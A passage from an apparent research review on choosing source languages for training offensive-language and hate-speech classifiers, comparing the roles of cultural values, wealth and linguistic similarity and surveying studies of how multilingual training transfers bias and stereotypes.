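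This does not necessarily contradict Claessens and colleagues. If Spanish-speaking countries resemble each other because Spain once ruled them, the resemblance will appear as an effect of empire in a model that includes empires, but as an effect of language in a model that includes only language and geography. If related languages make trade easier and trade makes values more alike, adjusting for trade will hide part of the influence of language. Either way, a developer who knows that two languages are related, but nothing about their speakers' history, is missing information that probably matters more than the relationship itself.

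Wealth is another possible explanation. *Cultural prerequisites of socioeconomic development* (2020), which covers 109 nations, found that combined scores for secular and cosmopolitan values were highest in Western Europe and its former colonies in Australasia and the Americas. Most of these places speak Germanic or Romance languages, but many are also rich. Claessens and colleagues found that countries with related languages tend to have similar incomes per person, so some of what they attribute to language may come from wealth.

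### Wealth, geography and religion since 1981

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, examined which traits countries with similar values have in common. They used 406,185 responses from 76 countries, collected over seven waves of the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. First they summarised the answers to 40 questions as a position on a two-dimensional map, which captured about 81% of the variation between countries. Then, for each wave, they estimated how strongly similarity in five traits predicted closeness on the map, holding the other four constant:

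| Similarity in | Wave 1 | Wave 3 | Wave 5 | Wave 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Geographic location | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Religion | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Income inequality | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Political rights | −0.29 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The analysis included only 11 countries from the first wave, which makes that wave's figures very uncertain, so the third wave, with 48 countries, is a better starting point. From the third wave on, wealth was always the strongest predictor. Geography became much more important, while inequality and political rights became less important. Jackson and Medvedev conclude that values have been converging within regions while diverging across the world.

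Language was not among the five traits, so some of the apparent effect of geography and religion may be due to language, since neighbouring countries often speak related languages. Claessens and colleagues included language but not wealth in their estimates for values, so some of the effect they attribute to language may be due to wealth. Bonikowski considered language alongside economic development and found no significant effect of linguistic heritage. This is a reason to suspect that the 80% figure overstates how much a developer can learn from language itself once the two countries' wealth and history are known.

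Claessens and colleagues also warn that correlations across countries can be spurious, because related countries resemble one another and so are not independent pieces of evidence. In simulations with strong shared ancestry and no causal connection between the two variables, ordinary regressions produced a false positive 36% of the time, instead of the 5% that researchers normally accept. When the team reanalysed 12 published correlations with better controls, half became compatible with no relationship.

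Countries' values have diverged most since 1981 on questions of tolerance. Jackson and Medvedev found that the spread between countries grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 94% on prostitution and 61% on euthanasia. The divergence slowed in the later survey waves, and 13 of the 40 values did not diverge at all. But tolerance is closely related to what moderation systems have to judge, as the disagreement over memes about LGBTQ+ people suggests.

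### Pairs of countries that break the pattern

Japan is one of the clearest examples of similar values without a related language. On Jackson and Medvedev's map of the latest wave, it is in the same cluster as Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Japanese has no established relationship to German, Dutch or English, so all three pairs have the maximum linguistic distance. The four countries do all have high incomes. However, the map leaves out about a fifth of the variation, and Japan could differ from the others on many individual norms.

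Brazil and Turkey also look alike on some measures, although Portuguese and Turkish are unrelated. Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, note that the countries score 38 and 37 for individualism on Hofstede's scale and are close on most of his other dimensions. But Brazilians vary more in their beliefs than Turks do, and the two countries are at opposite ends of a scale of tolerance for deviant behaviour. This could matter a great deal for offensive language. Two populations might have the same average opinion of a rude joke even if nearly everyone in one mildly disapproves, while many people in the other find it harmless and many find it intolerable.

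Hong Kong shows how shared institutions can matter more than how closely languages are related. Cantonese is related to Mandarin and not to English, but Muthukrishna and colleagues describe Hong Kong as culturally similar to both China and Britain, which governed it for more than a century.

Wealth alone does not explain the differences in values either. Income per person in Hong Kong and Canada was about $25,000 in 2000 and roughly doubled in both by 2020. Over that period, the average rating of homosexuality as justifiable, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew from 0.20 to 0.30.

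Another problem is that values can change much faster than languages, as they did in Australia and Pakistan. English shares only the Indo-European root with Urdu and Punjabi, for a linguistic distance of 0.97. When the survey first reached each country, 39% of Australians and 32% of Pakistanis named obedience as an important quality in a child. In the most recent survey, 18% of Australians and 49% of Pakistanis did. The gap reversed and grew from 7 percentage points to 31, while the linguistic distance stayed the same. Views on divorce already differed considerably at the start (0.45 in Australia and 0.10 in Pakistan on the scale of justifiability) and moved further apart, to 0.74 and 0.15.

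If a developer had chosen a source language in the 1980s partly because its speakers had similar values to speakers of the target language, that similarity could have disappeared by the 2020s. Labelled datasets can also become outdated, because they record the norms of the year when annotators labelled them.

The most direct evidence that speakers of closely related languages can disagree comes from countries that share a language. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that a language tree can barely distinguish Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States, although their cultures differ. All the posts in the five-country labelling experiment were also in English, so linguistic distance could not explain any of the disagreement.

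### Differences within a country

National averages also hide disagreement among people who live in the same place. Muthukrishna and colleagues measure cultural distance in a way that makes this visible, by borrowing a formula from population genetics:

cultural distance = (H_T − H_G) / H_T

Here H_T is how often two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and H_G is how often two people from the same group do. The distance is 0 if both groups answer in the same proportions, and 1 if everyone in one group says yes and everyone in the other says no. For example, a third of one group might say yes, and two thirds of another group of the same size. Two people from the combined population would then differ 50% of the time, and two from the same group 44% of the time, so the distance would be only 0.11. Most of the disagreement is within the groups, even though their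 majorities give opposite answers.

The same formula works for any two groups, including those within a country. *Cultural Distance Between Subnational Regions is Associated With Higher Conflict* applies it to more than 260,000 World Values Survey respondents in 95 countries, grouped by region, ethnicity, religion, education and income. Regions differ more in some countries than in others, and Muthukrishna and colleagues found that the United States is relatively homogeneous. A classifier whose results vary little across several American states may therefore vary more across regions in some other countries.

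Large internal differences can also make a country seem closer to others than it is. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries whose citizens disagree more among themselves, such as India and South Africa, tend to have averages nearer to those of the rest of the world. The average Indian answer might be close to another country's because opposing views within India cancel out, even if no group of Indians resembles that country's population.

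India also has major languages from two unrelated families. In Spolaore and Wacziarg's data, 72% of the population belongs to the Indo-Aryan group, whose languages include Hindi, and 25% to the Dravidian group, whose languages include Kannada. Hindi is therefore as far from Kannada on the language tree as it is from Finnish. But Hindi and Kannada speakers live under the same national government and share much of their daily culture, as the overlap between the two languages' metaphors suggests. Claessens and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people are generally more similar within national borders than across them, so an unrelated language from the same country may sometimes be a better source of labels than a related one from abroad.

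Country is not a sufficient guide either. Countries with many language groups are not generally more divided over values than countries with few, probably because people who speak the same language already disagree so much. A dataset labelled by university students in Delhi could be a poor match for Hindi speakers in a village in Bihar, even though the linguistic distance is zero and both groups have the same national survey average.

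## Transfer experiments: which source language works for socially judged tasks

The surveys suggest that speakers of closely related languages may have quite different cultural values, so a developer choosing a source language needs to know whether linguistic or cultural similarity matters more for the task. Researchers test this by training a model on each of several languages, testing each model on the other languages, and checking what the successful pairs have in common. Similar grammar helps most on grammatical tasks. On socially judged tasks, cultural similarity sometimes predicts success better than linguistic similarity does, but this evidence is fairly weak because the datasets differ in much more than language and culture.

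Parsing, or working out a sentence's grammatical structure, is a useful comparison because annotators' values hardly affect it. Blaschke and colleagues found that parsing scores on a given target language correlated at 0.57 with how similar the source language's syntax was. Picking the source with the most similar syntax gave scores 7 percentage points lower on average than the best available source. Trying the three most similar and keeping the best reduced the gap to 3 points. For classifying topics with mBERT's representations, no measure of similarity had a correlation above 0.27. Choosing a source for parsing because it had worked well for topics lowered parsing scores by 18 points. Advice based on parsing may therefore not apply to detecting insults.

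### Clues to culture in the language itself

The idea of choosing sources by culture goes back to *Cross-Cultural Similarity Features for Cross-Lingual Transfer Learning of Pragmatically Motivated Tasks* (Sun, Ahn and colleagues, 2020). The team proposed three measures of cultural similarity that need only text and dictionaries:

- How much speakers leave to context. Koreans can ask "Did you eat lunch?" without a word for "you", so pronouns make up a smaller share of Korean text than of English text. The measure compares the shares of pronouns and verbs in the two languages.
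- How well idioms survive word-for-word translation. "Like father, like son" has a close French equivalent, but the Japanese version is "a frog's child is a frog".
- How similarly the languages treat emotions. The team aligned the vocabularies of two languages as sets of vectors, then measured how far apart the words for 24 emotions ended up.

The third measure matched conventional cultural areas fairly well. When the team used it to link each language to its two nearest neighbours, 76% of the links stayed within a cultural area, compared with 59% when they used syntax.

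The team tested whether the measures help in choosing a source language. They fine-tuned mBERT on reviews in each of 16 languages and tested how well it classified reviews in the others as positive or negative. This gave the true ranking of sources for each target. They then trained a second model to predict the ranking from facts about each pair of languages, and tested it on a target language left out of its training.

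They scored the predictions by mean average precision. For each target, the three best sources count as right answers. At each right answer in the predicted list, they calculated what share of the list up to that point was right, then averaged the three shares to get the target's score. If the right answers are in first, second and fourth place, the score is (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/4) / 3, or 92%. Ranking the 15 candidates at random would score about 33% on average.

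On sentiment, the cultural measures alone scored 73.0%, and typology (distances in grammar and sound systems) scored 44.9%. On parsing, typology did best, at 58.0%. Adding the cultural measures to an existing set of 13 features raised the sentiment score from 71.3% to 76.0% but lowered the parsing score from 63.0% to 61.7%.

This is well above chance, but culture may not explain it. The "cultural" group also included the variety of words in each dataset, which depends partly on what the reviews are about. Removing the emotion measure, which best matched cultural areas, slightly improved the sentiment predictions. Features describing the datasets, mainly their size, scored 68.0% by themselves.

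Sun and colleagues therefore ran a small test of transfer to Turkish from Arabic, Japanese and Korean, using datasets of the same size and with the same share of positive reviews. Japanese and Korean have similar grammar to Turkish, while Arabic speakers have closer historical and cultural ties to Turkey. Arabic was the best source, followed by Korean and then Japanese. The ranking model without the cultural measures had put Japanese ahead of Arabic. This is one of the few direct comparisons between a grammatically similar source and a culturally closer one, but it covers only one target and three sources. Judging whether a customer liked a product also depends less on social norms than judging whether a remark is offensive.

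### Value surveys and offensive language

Zhou, Karamolegkou and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Compass*, applied the same approach to offensive language and added survey data. They used nine datasets in eight languages from nine countries, with separate English datasets for Britain and the United States. They fine-tuned XLM-R on each dataset and tested it on the other eight, giving 72 source-target pairs.

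The ranking model received six ratios comparing the two countries' values. Each ratio is the source country's score on one of Hofstede's six dimensions divided by the target country's score, so a ratio of 1 means that the scores are the same. The sentiment and parsing datasets do not record a country, so for those tasks each language's score on a dimension was the average across countries where it is the only official language.

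The mean average precision of each kind of information by itself was as follows:

| Information used to rank sources | Parsing (%) | Sentiment (%) | Offensive language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofstede scores | 34.5 | 55.8 | 53.7 |
| Sun's measures plus vocabulary variety | 54.4 | 73.2 | 53.8 |
| Typology | 58.1 | 49.9 | 40.0 |
| Shared vocabulary | 35.5 | 34.2 | 40.7 |
| Geography | 34.1 | 24.9 | 30.6 |

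For choosing a source language, cultural values were better than typology for offensive language and much worse for parsing, as we would expect if the best source for a norm-laden task is one whose speakers have similar norms. Adding the Hofstede scores to three existing feature sets also improved results for offensive language, from 47.5% to 51.2%, from 51.7% to 70.3%, and from 57.8% to 73.3%.

However, 53.7% is less impressive than it looks, because a random ordering of the eight candidates would score about 53% if three sources count as right answers and about 43% if two do. The study describes its metric as covering the top three, but it reports scores as low as 21% for single targets, which would be impossible with three right answers. The fairer baseline is therefore probably 43%. Cultural values beat it by about ten points, while typology did no better than guessing.

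Nine targets are also too few for a reliable average. Cultural values beat typology on six of them, but leaving out Polish cuts the average lead from 14 points to 7.

The datasets also differ in size and in what the annotators were looking for:

| Target | What counted as offensive | Posts | Best source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Offensive language | 37,480 | Korean |
| Chilean Spanish | Profanity, insults, hate speech | 9,834 | British English |
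| German | Hate speech | 10,278 | Turkish |
| Hindi | Offensive language, hate speech, defamation | 8,192 | Chilean Spanish |
| Korean | Offensive language | 40,429 | British English |
| British English | Six categories, including insults and outrage | 11,190 | American English |
| American English | The same six categories | 9,086 | British English |
| Polish | Cyberbullying, hate speech | 10,041 | Chilean Spanish |
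| Turkish | Offensive language | 34,792 | Chilean Spanish |

Some of these results fit neither explanation well. The three best sources for German were Turkish, Korean and Chilean Spanish. Neither English dataset was among them, although English is closely related to German. Chilean Spanish was the best source for Hindi, Polish and Turkish, although India, Poland and Turkey are not obviously close in culture to Chile or to each other. Perhaps the Chilean annotators' broad definition, which includes profanity, made their dataset a good source for many targets. The British and American datasets were each other's best source, but they share a language, a set of categories and a collection method as well as much of their culture.

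The ranking model could also have used the Hofstede scores without learning anything about values. Six ratios are enough to identify a country, so the model might have learned that the Chilean dataset is a good source and identified it by its scores. It is also unclear which values matter. Leaving out uncertainty avoidance, one of the dimensions that replicated poorly, lowered the performance of one of the three best feature combinations from 57.5% to 46.1% but barely changed that of the other two.

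Finally, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the transfer was not strictly zero-shot, because they used labelled examples in the target language to decide when to stop training. The study is reasonable evidence that survey data can help predict which offensive-language dataset to use, but it does not establish that shared values are the reason.

### Korean and English as sources for Chinese

*Cross-Cultural Transfer Learning for Chinese Offensive Language Detection* (Zhou, Cabello and colleagues, 2023), a companion study by an overlapping team, examined Chinese as a target in more detail by comparing Korean and English as sources. The three languages belong to different families, so family relatedness cannot explain a difference between the two sources.

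On Chinese test posts, the large version of XLM-R had an F1 score of 0.79 after training on Chinese, 0.63 after training on Korean and 0.29 after training on English. Cutting the Korean dataset to about the size of the English one made little difference. To check whether the model processed Korean better than English, the team translated everything into English and repeated the experiment with models trained only on English. The Korean dataset still gave far better results, with an F1 of 0.66 compared with 0.27 for the original English dataset, so the language of the training text was not the main cause of the gap.

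Culture remains a possible explanation, but so does the definition of the task. The Korean and Chinese annotators both marked offensive language on several topics. The English dataset covers only hate speech against immigrants and women, so an ordinary insult in it may count as harmless. A classifier trained on it will miss many Chinese insults even if Americans and Chinese people would find the same ones offensive. The English-trained model was 63.8% accurate, only slightly better than the 60.4% it would have scored by flagging nothing. Zhou and colleagues note that it flagged posts only when the language was more severe. They found it especially poor on insults about people's region of origin, which the English data doesn't cover.

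They also looked for similar sentences with opposite labels in the Chinese and Korean datasets. In one pair, the Chinese post, labelled inoffensive, asks what is wrong with black people opposing discrimination, and the Korean post, labelled offensive, asks whether racism has disappeared now that America has had a black president. These sentences share a topic but make different points, so a single annotator could easily have labelled the first inoffensive and the second offensive.

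The more useful result comes from the few-shot experiments, in which the team added between one and several thousand Chinese examples to the training data. With up to 50 Chinese examples, including English data made the classifier worse, while including Korean data made it better. Both clearly helped with between 50 and 500 examples, and neither made much difference beyond 500. The F1 score rose fastest over the first few hundred examples. So the choice of source language matters most when a developer has almost no local labels, and a modest number of local labels can make up for a bad choice.

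### When a close relative is the worst source

Nozza (2021), in *Exposing the limits of Zero-shot Cross-lingual Hate Speech Detection*, chose English, Italian and Spanish datasets with consistent definitions and collection methods, which removes part of the problem with the Chinese comparison. Nozza also separated hate speech against immigrants from hate speech against women, and the best source turned out to depend on the target of the hatred. Fine-tuned versions of mBERT had these F1 scores:

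| Trained on | Tested on | Hate against immigrants | Hate against women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Italian | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Spanish | Italian | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| English | Italian | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Spanish | Spanish | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Italian | Spanish | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| English | Spanish | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Italian and Spanish are closely related, and each was a better source than English for detecting hatred of immigrants but a worse one for detecting hatred of women. XLM-R also did worse with them than with English in the tests on women. *Multilingual Auxiliary Tasks Training* (2022), which reanalysed these results, counts a transfer as failed if the score drops by more than a quarter compared with training in the target language. By that standard, four of the six transfers for detecting hatred of women failed.

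The main cause was swearing. Italians use *porca puttana*, which literally insults a woman, as an exclamation of annoyance, like "bloody hell". One tweet in the dataset uses it while asking how anyone could break a washing machine. The zero-shot model correctly labelled 9 of the 294 Italian test tweets with this or a similar expression, while a model trained on Italian correctly labelled 291. The zero-shot model apparently read the individual words as an insult to a woman.

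Of the two kinds of error discussed earlier, this is closer to a misreading than to concept shift. An English speaker who learned how Italians use the phrase would presumably agree that the washing-machine tweet does not express hatred of women. But the effect is similar to that of an imported norm, because the classifier would label ordinary Italians' swearing at appliances as misogyny.

These expressions appeared in 29% of the Italian test tweets and 78% of the Spanish ones, partly because researchers collected the tweets by keyword search, so the error would probably affect a smaller share of everyday posts. When Nozza removed the expressions from the training data, the score for transfer from Spanish to Italian rose from 0.34 to 0.63, but the score for Italian to Spanish barely improved.

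A few labeled tweets in the target language helped here too. Adding 1% of the Italian training data, or about 25 tweets, to the English and Spanish data raised the average Italian score from 0.44 to 0.66. Adding a similar number of Spanish tweets to the English and Italian data raised the Spanish score from 0.60 to 0.70.

### Hate speech across fourteen languages

The largest of these comparisons supports choosing a source language by linguistic similarity. Bokaei and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B on hate speech in each of 14 languages and tested it on the other 13, giving 182 pairs. Where they had enough data, they used about 9,000 training posts per language. They treated offensive posts that weren't labelled as hate speech as not hateful. This reduced the differences between the datasets' definitions, though the annotators had still followed different guidelines.

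Transfer correlated at 0.46 with the similarity of the two languages' typological features, at 0.35 with the overlap between their data collection periods, and at −0.19 with the difference in dataset size. *Language Distances are Practical for Equitable Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) likewise lists abusive language among the tasks on which linguistic distance predicts success. The best pair in the 14-language study was Urdu to Hindi, with an F1 of 85, the same as training on Hindi. The two are nearly the same spoken language, although most Hindi speakers live in India and Urdu is the national language of Pakistan. If differences in norms between the two countries hurt the transfer, other advantages, such as an Urdu training set twice the size of the Hindi one, made up for it.

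The correlation of 0.46 may overstate how much linguistic similarity helps a developer choose a source. It pools all 182 pairs, so it also reflects which test sets are easy. English, French, German and Spanish resemble each other, and models trained on each scored at least 90 on their own test sets, compared with 75 for Korean and Chinese. Those four datasets also came from the same compilation and covered the same years. These factors could improve transfer among the four languages and raise the correlation, even if linguistic similarity did not help. Blaschke and colleagues avoided the test-set problem by calculating a separate correlation for each target.

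Some distant pairs also worked very well. A model trained on Indonesian had an F1 of 79 on Persian, compared with 80 for a model trained on Persian. *Culture Matters in Toxic Language Detection in Persian* (2025), an earlier study by the same team, found that Arabic helped more than English and that Indonesian alone did better still. The team suggests that Persian, Arabic and Indonesian speakers share a culture of hate speech centred on religion and politics. This is plausible because Iran, Indonesia and most Arabic-speaking countries have Muslim majorities. But the team did not measure cultural distance, and in the later study the Indonesian training set was more than four times as large as the Persian one.

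The ability to detect explicit hatred transferred between almost any two languages. A model trained on Persian recognised as hateful a French post telling members of a "filthy race" to die. A model trained on Spanish caught Chinese posts with crude insults to feminists but missed one that disparaged women through a story about a Tang dynasty emperor ruined by his consort's family. Training on Korean worked considerably better on both kinds of Chinese post. The examples were chosen by hand, so they cannot show how common each kind of error is, but they suggest that a dataset full of slurs will make transfer look better than a dataset of posts whose meaning depends on shared history.

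### Moral dilemmas with the answer built in

A recent study appears to contradict the idea that culture matters for transfer. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on moral dilemmas in one language at a time and tested it in six: Chinese, English, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish. Training on Korean raised the F1 score in Hindi by 2.1 points, and training on Hindi raised the Korean score by the same amount. The two languages are unrelated, but both put the verb at the end of the sentence. Chinese and Korean speakers share a Confucian heritage, yet training on Chinese raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. The study concludes that linguistic rather than cultural similarity drives transfer.

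However, the correct answers depend on a character's stated values, not on what Koreans or Indians think. Each item describes a dilemma and asks whether an action is acceptable from the character's perspective. In one, a fire chief in Oregon lets firefighters take home wood from trees they cut down, and the question is whether punishing the chief is acceptable. The character values ethical conduct in public service but also believes in forgiving honest mistakes, so the correct answer is "ambiguous".

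The team adapted the dilemmas to each culture, for example by replacing Amazon with a Korean technology company, and native speakers checked the results. But the instructions were to preserve the values at stake, so the right answer stays the same by design. In the training data, too, the characters' values determine the right answers, rather than any community's moral judgements. A larger model wrote the dilemmas and characters, and the team trained Qwen on its own reasoning whenever that reasoning led to the answer the character's values implied.

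The test therefore measures whether a model can read a long description in Hindi and apply the values in it. This skill is useful, and practice in a similar language could plausibly improve it. But a higher score does not mean that the model agrees more with Hindi speakers about right and wrong, because the test includes no questions that different communities would answer differently.

The differences are small even as evidence about language. The Hindi test has 1,385 items, so a single accuracy score near 50% would have a margin of error of about 2.6 points either way, although comparing two models on the same items narrows this. Lee and colleagues report the transfer results for one model, without margins of error. The original model also did worst in Hindi and Korean, which left the most room for improvement in those languages. The language pattern also has an exception. Training on English,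 Spanish or Malay improved results in the other two, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the languages' word order and Latin script. Chinese has the same basic word order but did not follow this pattern, which they attribute to its script.

### Whether the results conflict

The moral-reasoning result is consistent with the findings on offensive language, because only the offensive-language tasks have answers that can vary between communities. A model that has learned Korean norms can therefore do badly on Chinese insults, but those norms do not hurt its performance on a moral-reasoning question that includes the values it should apply.

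The two large comparisons of offensive language and hate speech disagree more seriously. In *Cultural Compass*, typology was no better than chance at choosing sources, but in the 14-language study it was the strongest predictor measured. One reason may be that *Cultural Compass* combined insults, profanity and hate speech into a single category, so differences in definition could have hidden any benefit from similar languages. Another may be that it ranked sources separately for each target, so easy test sets could not inflate its result as they could the pooled correlation. The models also differed, and all were small by current standards.

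The 14-language study also did not measure cultural distance, so it could not have found an effect of it. Speakers of related languages have somewhat more similar values on average, so part of the 0.46 may reflect culture. The Hofstede scores may also partly reflect other things that neighbouring countries share, such as the topics people argue about online.

The most consistent sign that culture matters is the pairing of Korean and Chinese. Korean was the best source for Chinese in *Cultural Compass*, and the two languages also formed a cluster in the 14-language study, which used different Chinese data. They belong to different language families, but Korean has borrowed many words from Chinese, so linguistic similarity could be part of the explanation.

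A cleaner experiment would take one target language and compare source languages that are linguistically close to it but culturally distant with ones that are culturally close but linguistically distant. The Turkish test did this for sentiment, on a very small scale. Doing it for offensive language would require comparable local labels and training sets of equal size. Bokaei and colleagues call for datasets that hold linguistic similarity constant, which would be easiest within a single language. For example, one model could be trained on labels from Mexican annotators and another on labels from Spanish annotators, and both tested on posts labelled by Chileans. If the source with closer values still did better across many such comparisons, language could not explain the difference.

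## Controlled experiments: what bias and values training in another language brings in

Most of the transfer experiments measured accuracy, which is weak evidence of whether a model has picked up another community's attitudes. Other researchers vary the training language and measure bias or values instead. They find that training in other languages changes how a model treats social groups and answers questions about values, but the result is rarely a copy of the source community's values. Explicit judgements in the training data carry over most reliably, whatever language they are in.

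### Separating pre-training from labels

In *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (2023), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez tested sentiment classifiers in Chinese, English, German, Japanese and Spanish. The classifiers rate a text from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). The researchers used counterfactual evaluation, changing one detail of a sentence and measuring how the output changes. For example, "The conversation with him was irritating" and "The conversation with her was irritating" should get the same score, and any difference must come from the changed word.

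Most of the sentence pairs came from a companion study, *Bias Beyond English* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Lopez and colleagues, 2023), which adapted English templates with the help of native speakers. All five languages have gender pairs. The pairs for race and migration use locally relevant groups. The English pairs contrast African American and European American first names, and the German ones contrast phrases such as "the Turk" with a plain "him". The Japanese pairs name minorities such as Koreans, and the Spanish ones use first names associated with migrants. The team lacked the resources to build a Chinese set for race. Each set has between 2,004 and 6,360 pairs.

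The measure of bias is the average difference in score:

bias = (1/N) Σ [R(sᵢ | a) − R(sᵢ | b)]

Here N is the number of pairs, and R is the classifier's score for sentence sᵢ in the version that names the privileged group (a) or the other group (b). The result ranges from −4 to 4. A positive value means the classifier scores sentences about women or minorities lower, a negative value means it scores sentences about men or the majority lower, and 0 means no difference on average.

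Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues use 0.12 as a yardstick, which is 3% of the range and about the most that an earlier study found in typical English systems. A classifier reaches 0.12 if it scores the minority version one point lower in 12 pairs out of 100, or four points lower in 3 pairs out of 100. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so a classifier can have a bias of 0 and still treat many pairs unequally. The team therefore also tabulated how individual scores changed.

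They compared three systems in each language:

| System | Pre-trained model | Labelled reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Monolingual | BERT for the target language | 200,000 in the target language |
| Multilingual with local labels | mBERT | The same 200,000 |
| Zero-shot | mBERT | About 2 million in English |

The first two systems have the same labels, so any difference between them comes from the pre-trained model. The last two have the same pre-trained model, so any difference comes from the English reviews. The total change is the sum of the two:

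B(zero-shot) − B(monolingual) = [B(multilingual) − B(monolingual)] + [B(zero-shot) − B(multilingual)]

Zero-shot transfer usually raised bias, and the increase came more often from multilingual pre-training than from the English labels. Racial bias in German rose the most. Switching from a German BERT to mBERT, with both trained on the same German reviews, produced a classifier that often gave sentences about minorities the lowest possible score. Training mBERT on English reviews instead reduced this problem but still left more bias than in the monolingual system. For Spanish sentences about migrants, the English reviews caused most of the increase in bias. Racial bias in English and Japanese barely changed.

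The averages don't show how large some of the errors were. In Chinese, the monolingual and zero-shot systems had average gender biases of similar size in opposite directions. The monolingual system's errors were mostly one point, while the zero-shot system often swung from one end of the scale to the other.

The changes in gender bias suggest that grammar matters as much as attitudes. The team had predicted that multilingual pre-training would reduce gender bias in German and Spanish, where other words change form to match a noun's gender, and increase it in Chinese, English and Japanese, where they mostly don't. The results matched the prediction in all five languages. In Japanese, the new bias was against men, which is hard to explain as prejudice against women carried over from other languages.

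Racial bias seems more likely to come from text in other languages. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had not expected it to transfer between languages, because the targets of racial hostility vary so much from place to place. They suggest that hostility to Arabs, for example, may be common to text in several Western languages, while English text is unlikely to contain much about Okinawans. This would explain why German was affected and Japanese was not, but the team did not test this explanation.

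The design doesn't fully isolate the effect of language. mBERT divides its capacity among 104 languages and splits words differently from a German BERT, and the team acknowledges that differences like these could have raised bias. The English training set also had ten times as many labeled reviews. In the companion study, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that classifiers built on a single-language BERT were much less biased than simple classifiers without pre-training, so pre-training doesn't always increase bias.

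Many developers use a distilled model, a smaller one that imitates the original, to save computing power. Distillation reduced racial bias in the zero-shot systems but often made gender bias worse.

### A from-scratch comparison with the opposite result

In *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) concluded that multilingual pre-training reduces bias. They trained one model each on English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, and a sixth on all five. Each model had about 2.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on about 52 billion tokens (pieces of words). The multilingual model's data contained a fifth of each single-language collection.

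One test, CrowS-Pairs, has 1,508 pairs of sentences. One sentence expresses a stereotype about a disadvantaged group, and the other is nearly identical but names a different group. An unbiased model should prefer the stereotype half the time. The other test, BBQ, asks questions about short stories, such as which of two people is bad at maths. Some stories give the answer, while others don't, in which case the right answer is that it's unclear. The multilingual model was closer to neutral on CrowS-Pairs in all five languages and had higher overall accuracy on BBQ.

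However, the multilingual model may have seemed less biased partly because it had learned less. It did better than the single-language models when the BBQ story left the answer open, but worse when the story provided it. On a separate reading comprehension test, it scored 27% to 30%, depending on the language, compared with 32% to 35% for the single-language models. Guessing would score 25%. A model that can barely process a story has little chance to apply a stereotype to it. Nie and colleagues interpret the BBQ pattern as caution, but they also suggest that the model lacked common-sense knowledge because it was trained on so little text in each language.

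The two studies also differ in several other ways:

| | Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Existing BERT and mBERT | New models, trained from scratch |
| Languages in the multilingual model | 104 | 5, all European |
| Amount of pre-training text | Not matched | Matched |
| Further training | Labelled product reviews | None |
| Groups in the tests | Mostly chosen for each language | Mostly American, then translated |

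The from-scratch study better isolates the effect of multilingual pre-training, but the sentiment study is closer to what developers do, and its test sentences name groups that face prejudice locally. Both results could be right, since text in 104 languages may bring in attitudes that text in five neighbouring languages does not. The CrowS-Pairs result deserves less weight than the BBQ one. Nie and colleagues cite a review in which 97% of CrowS-Pairs items were judged inadmissible, and they had to remove one pair that included the sentence "Vince was rich, so he had very little money."

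Other evidence on this point is also mixed. Nie and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Levy and others in which fine-tuning sentiment classifiers in several languages amplified bias more than multilingual pre-training did. This is roughly the opposite of the three-system comparison's result.

A recent experiment by Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Double Trouble*, settles a narrower question: whether a second language changes what a model associates with English words. They trained 40 small models that were identical in design. Some trained only on English, and the rest on English and one of eight other languages, including Chinese, Persian and Ukrainian. The team then measured where 1,000 English concepts fell on 50 scales inside each model, such as whether "wedding dress" was closer to "red" or "white". Even two English-only models differ a little, because training starts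 from random numbers, so the team subtracted this ordinary variation:

excess difference = difference(English-only, bilingual) − average difference(English-only, English-only)

The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons (eight languages under four conditions), though the margins of error were wide for some languages. In the strictest condition, the bilingual and English-only models were trained on the same amount of English but shared no English documents. Different second languages could move the same concept in opposite directions.

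So the second language has an effect beyond chance, at least in small models. But this doesn't mean that a model trained on Chinese places concepts where Chinese speakers would, because the researchers wrote the scales themselves and measured internal representations (the subject of the next section) rather than the models' answers.

### Stereotypes in four languages

If a model picks up stereotypes from other languages, its associations in Hindi should partly match what Americans or Russians believe, even after accounting for what Indians believe. In *Multilingual Large Language Models Leak Human Stereotypes across Language Boundaries*, Cao, Sotnikova and colleagues (2025) tested this for Chinese, English, Hindi and Russian. They asked people from China, the United States, India and Russia how their society views 30 groups, including housewives, immigrants and local groups such as Gujaratis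 and Muscovites. Participants rated each group on 16 scales, such as cold to warm. Of the 286 participants, 151 passed the quality checks.

The team then measured how strongly mBERT, mT5 and GPT-3.5 associated each group with each trait, and fitted this equation for each target language:

M = α₁H(English) + α₂H(Russian) + α₃H(Chinese) + α₄H(Hindi) + βL + C

M is the model's associations in the target language, each H is the human stereotypes from one survey, L is the associations of a model trained only on the target language, and C is a constant. If the target is Hindi and α₁ is clearly above zero, the model's Hindi associations resemble American stereotypes to a degree that Indian stereotypes and Hindi text can't explain. The team calls this stereotype leakage.

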